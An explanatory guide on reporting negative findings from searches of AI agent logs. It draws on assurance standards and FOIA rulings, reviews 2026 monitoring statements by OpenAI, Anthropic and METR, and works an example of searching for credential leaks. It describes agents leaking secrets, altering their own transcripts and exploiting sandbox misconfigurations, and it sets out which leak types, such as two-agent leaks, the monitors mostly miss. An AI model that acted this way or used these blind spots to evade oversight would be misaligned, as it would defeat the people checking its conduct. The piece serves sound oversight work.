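An auditor who checks a company's sustainability report can offer two levels of assurance. Reasonable assurance, the higher level, ends in a positive opinion that the report gives a fair picture. Limited assurance takes less work, and its conclusion is worded negatively. In the model texts in *Sustainability Assurance Illustrative Reports* (2025), by the staff of the international auditing standards body IAASB, the auditor states that "nothing has come to our attention that causes us to believe" the report does not give a fair picture.

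An auditor who had done no work could truthfully write the same sentence. IAASB's *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), the general standard for this kind of work, therefore requires the auditor to do enough to raise readers' confidence by a meaningful amount, summarise that work in the report, and state that the assurance is "substantially lower" than the fuller kind. If the evidence is insufficient, the auditor must do more work. If that isn't possible, the auditor must qualify the conclusion, decline to give one or withdraw, even if nothing suspicious has turned up.

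Some of the standard's smaller rules also suit log searches. If a problem affects only part of the subject, the auditor can give a conclusion "except for" that part, as the credentials team could do for its 4,000 sessions without a transcript. The auditor can also give separate conclusions on different parts, with different levels of assurance. An auditor who reports with a symbol must also provide a written report that readers can easily get, so a dashboard that showed only a green tick would break the rules.

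### "No responsive records"

Under the US Freedom of Information Act, members of the public can ask federal agencies for records. If an agency replies that it found none and the requester sues, the agency has to show that its search was adequate.

In *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. Federal Bureau of Investigation* (Tatel, 2017), a federal appeals court expected an agency that had found no records to explain how it had searched. An FBI agent had posed as an Associated Press employee to get tracking software onto a suspect's computer, and two press organisations asked for records about this tactic. The FBI replied to one request that it had no such records. In sworn statements, it listed the divisions it had asked and reported that they had "completed" their searches, but it did not describe which files they had searched or how. The court ruled against the FBI because a requester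 needs those details to challenge a search and a judge needs them to assess it.

The FBI's lawyer argued that the request was too vague for the usual rule about search terms. Tatel replied that the FBI could have explained this difficulty and how it had tried to get around it. The court also found that the FBI should have searched its Director's office, because the Director had publicly defended the tactic.

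A partial list of search terms is not enough to support a negative finding. In *Accuracy in Media v. Central Intelligence Agency* (Millett, 2025), the court rejected a CIA search for records of Americans missing since the Vietnam War. The CIA said it had found nothing using terms "such as" "Vietnam", "prisoners of war" and "image". These did not include "Laos", where some of the sightings were reported, or "live sighting", even though the search was supposed to cover 1,400 live-sighting reports. The CIA said the terms were only a selection but never disclosed the rest, and the court refused to assume that the full list was better.

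The credentials team should therefore attach its complete pattern list and scanner prompt to the report. If publishing them would help an agent or an employee evade the next search, the team can share them only with reviewers.

Neither the courts nor *ISAE 3000* requires a measured miss rate. The courts judge a search by its methods and accept that a reasonable search may miss some records. *ISAE 3000* treats the level of assurance as something auditors can't normally quantify. But a team searching logs can estimate its miss rate by planting leaks and counting how many it misses.

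### What the report has to state

1. The question, in the words the team fixed before the search, including the severity threshold.
2. The population, with the number of sessions and the records the team used to list them.
3. The share recorded, meaning how many of those sessions left a transcript, and whether an agent could have altered it.
4. The share examined and how, taken from the manifest.
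5. The sensitivity of the whole pipeline, with its interval and the number of planted cases of each type.
6. The size and result of the elusion sample, with the limit that follows from it.
7. Known exclusions, including any that the team could not count.
8. The date on which the team finished gathering evidence.
9. What would change the answer, described specifically enough that somebody could watch for it.

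Readers also need to know who did the work, what they could see and who could edit the result. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) gives this information at the top. The reviewers relied only on Anthropic's internal report and call their review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it redacted nothing, and its comments led only to minor changes. Readers have less of this information about a review in which METR and Redwood Research tested OpenAI's monitoring. *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that OpenAI could redact sensitive information and that the reviewers could not independently disclose the redactions.

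### A scale of wordings

The strength of the wording should depend on what the team has done. The table runs from the weakest statement to the strongest:

| Wording | When the team may use it |
|---|---|
| "We have not searched for this." | Nobody put this question to the log, even if a search for something else covered the same transcripts |
| "The evidence can't settle this." | The deciding records are missing, or the search failed |
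| "We have found none so far." | The search is unfinished, or the team can't yet define exactly what it covered |
| "We searched these sessions by this method and found none. We don't know how often the method misses a case." | The manifest is complete, but nobody has measured the sensitivity |
| "We found none. In tests, the search reported this share of cases." | The team has tested the whole pipeline with planted cases and gives the interval |
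| "We found none, and would probably have found one." | The chance that the search would report a case, including the chance that the log recorded it, is above 50% even at the bottom of the interval |

The scale leaves out "there were none", because only a session's complete record can support that.

Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes a good example of the fourth wording. The Hugging Face investigators had noticed no lying by the model that helped them, but said "we are not confident we would have detected it".

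For the credentials search as a whole, the bottom of the sensitivity interval is 62.5%, and the log holds 98% of the sessions. The product is 61%, so the team could use the strongest wording. But the overall sensitivity depends on how many leaks of each type the team planted. Taken separately, only one of the four types qualifies:

| Type of leak | Chance of a report, at the bottom of the interval | Strongest wording allowed |
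|---|---|---|
| Key in the outgoing command | 78% | "would probably have found one" |
| Uploaded file | 48% | "in tests, the search reported 20 of 30" |
| Session cookie or encoded key | 42% | "in tests, the search reported 13 of 20" |
| Two agents involved | 6% | "in tests, the search reported 2 of 10" |

The 50% threshold is the weakest reasonable meaning of "probably". If a miss would have serious consequences, the team can require 80% or 90% instead.

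### Three published statements

Three organisations published negative findings about AI agents in 2026. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes five months of monitoring at OpenAI that found no real conversations at the highest severity level. On 31 August, Anthropic reported finding no escapes from its own sandbox tooling. The same day, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found no evidence of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations. The OpenAI column below relies on Tarre's news report, which may omit details from the original.

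| Field | OpenAI, March | Anthropic, 31 August | METR, 31 August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Partly: conduct that conflicts with a user's intent or company rules, with "coherent scheming" as an example of the top level | Stated: a model exploits a flaw in the sandbox to reach systems it should be walled off from | Partly: "hacking third parties", without a definition |
| Population | Mostly: tens of millions of internal coding sessions over five months | Partly: "recent" internal evaluations of pre-release models | Partly: "our evaluations" |
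| Share recorded | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Share examined and how | Stated: over 99.9%, read by GPT-5.4 Thinking, with people reviewing suspicious cases | Partly: automated monitors, but no share | Not stated, beyond "initial scan" |
| Sensitivity | Stated to be unknown on real traffic | Not stated | Not stated |
| Elusion sample | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Exclusions | Stated: mainly bespoke or local set-ups | Partly: evaluations outside its own tooling, but not how many | Not stated |
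| Date | Partly: five months, without exact dates | Publication date only | Publication date only |
| What would change the answer | Partly: more targeted tests could measure the misses | Not stated | Partly: a fuller update to follow |

OpenAI's statement is the most complete and qualifies for the fourth wording, because the company reports its coverage and admits that it can't yet confidently measure its misses. The company also discloses about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many of them from its own deliberate tests. If the monitor had rated a serious case too low, reviewers might still have seen it among those alerts.

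The large number of sessions adds less confidence than it seems to. If the monitor gives half of all serious cases the top rating, it has about a 3% chance of missing five out of five, so five or more cases would be unlikely. If it gives only 1% of them that rating, there is still a 13% chance that 200 serious cases would produce no top-level alerts. These figures assume that misses are independent, and they are the same for ten thousand sessions as for ten million. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, which gives OpenAI some evidence of its sensitivity. But employees tend to report what they can easily notice, so this is a weak test of subtle cases.

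The 99.9% figure from March applies only to internal coding traffic. CNA's *AI safety group METR finds flaws in OpenAI's internal monitoring system* (2026) reports an outside estimate that the system could cover only about 75% to 94% of internal agent traffic from GPT-5.5 and models at least as capable. The reviewers assessed the system as it stood on and before 21 July, according to The Straits Times. The two figures cover different traffic at different times, so the second does not disprove the first. But applying the March figure to all internal agent traffic from these models in July would have underestimated the unmonitored share by a factor of at least 60.

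Anthropic defines what it was looking for more precisely than the other two. It also reports that models had used various sandbox misconfigurations, none of which led to a compromise of outside systems. Near misses like these help readers judge the risk. But the statement gives no dates or count, so readers can't tell whether a particular evaluation was among the "recent" ones, and the statement supports only "we have found none so far".

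METR's two sentences are a side note in a post about attacks on its own systems, and their modest wording suits an unfinished search. They also qualify for the third wording. By early December 2026, web searches had not found the fuller update METR had promised to share "soon".

The same post contains a better negative finding, with an argument that an outsider can question step by step. METR had accidentally exposed some sensitive transcripts through a public website that attackers were probing. METR believes the attackers did not get them, because they would have had to discover and exploit a bug, then find and download the files without triggering an error message. The post also gives a reason not to rely on the absence of an alarm. In an earlier incident, a thief used a stolen key for three weeks and consumed about $600,000 worth of credits.

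### The report on the credentials search

The pipeline's version was:

> No suspicious activity found.

The team replaces it with a conclusion and a table:

> We found no case in which a coding agent sent a working credential outside the company in October 2026. If an agent had put a key directly into an outgoing command, we would probably have found it. We are less sure about uploaded files, session cookies and encoded keys, and our search is poor at finding leaks that involve two agents. We draw no conclusion about 4,000 sessions that left no transcript.

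| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Question | Did any coding agent send a password, access key, session cookie or other secret that opens an account to an address outside the company's control, while the secret still worked? We fixed this definition before the search. |
| Population | The 200,000 sessions on the model provider's bill for 1–31 October. |
| Recorded | 196,000 sessions (98%) left a transcript. A few experimental agents had administrator rights and could have altered theirs. |
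| Examined | A keyword and pattern filter checked all 196,000 transcripts and set aside 186,000. A language model read 9,400 of the others to the end and 600 in part. We attach the manifest, the pattern list and the prompt. |
| Sensitivity | The pipeline reported 72 of 100 planted leaks (95% interval 62.5–79.9%): 37 of 40 keys in commands, 20 of 30 uploaded files, 13 of 20 cookies or encoded keys, and 2 of 10 leaks involving two agents. |
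| Elusion sample | Staff who had not built the filter read 3,000 of the 186,000, drawn at random, and found no real leaks. They caught 45 of 50 planted ones. The upper limit is about 207 transcripts with a leak, at 95% confidence. |
| Exclusions | The 4,000 sessions without a transcript, the unread ends of 600 long transcripts, and any agents that employees ran on personal accounts. |
| Lesser findings | Agents sent 23 expired or test keys outside. Another 63 scheduled jobs uploaded files without the required scan. We read all of those files, found no working keys and corrected the template. |
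| Date | We finished gathering evidence on 20 November 2026. |
| What would change this answer | Somebody uses a company key from an unfamiliar address; the network gateway shows an outgoing connection that matches no transcript; we find an unlisted session or an altered transcript. |
| Remaining doubt | If you thought a leak was 10% likely before the search, you should now think it about 3% likely. If you thought it was 50% likely, the figure is about 23%. Both assume that real leaks resemble the planted ones and that the transcripts are accurate. |

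A busy manager can read just the four sentences above the table. Anyone forwarding the conclusion should include all four, because the first alone would mislead almost as much as the line it replaces.

### Accepting, widening or escalating

A manager who reads the report can accept the answer and take no further action, widen the search to more of the log or to other records, or escalate. Escalating means asking somebody in authority to act as if a leak had happened, for example by replacing every key. IAASB's standard is based on the same principle, that readers need more assurance when a wrong conclusion would hurt them more.

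The manager should choose the option with the lowest expected cost. Write q for the probability of a leak after the search, L for the loss if a leak goes unaddressed, and w for the share of remaining leaks that a wider search would find:

accept = q × L

widen = cost of the wider search + q × (1 − w) × L

escalate = cost of acting

The formulas assume that acting prevents the whole loss and that replacing a single key costs little once a wider search has found the leak. L should include losses to customers and other outsiders.

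For the company, q is 3.2%. The obvious way to widen the search is to have the scanner read the 186,000 transcripts that the filter set aside. This would recover about 15 of the 28 planted leaks that the pipeline missed. Some real leaks would be in sessions without a transcript, so w is about one half. The reading costs $28,000, and dismissing false flags would bring the total to about $60,000 if staff time costs $50 an hour. Suppose that replacing every key would cost $400,000:

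| Loss from an unaddressed leak | Accept | Widen | Escalate | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $32,000 | $76,000 | $400,000 | Accept |
| $10 million | $320,000 | $220,000 | $400,000 | Widen |
| $50 million | $1.6 million | $860,000 | $400,000 | Escalate |

A stronger initial suspicion can change the choice. If the team had put the chance of a leak at 50% before the search, q would be 23%. Even with a loss of $1 million, the expected cost would be about $230,000 for accepting and about $175,000 for widening.

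If nobody has measured the sensitivity, the team should either measure it before deciding or calculate q with the lowest sensitivity it considers plausible. If the evidence can't settle the question at all, q stays where it was before the search. With a 10% chance of a leak and a possible loss of $10 million, accepting would have an expected cost of $1 million. If no other records exist to search, the company should replace the keys.
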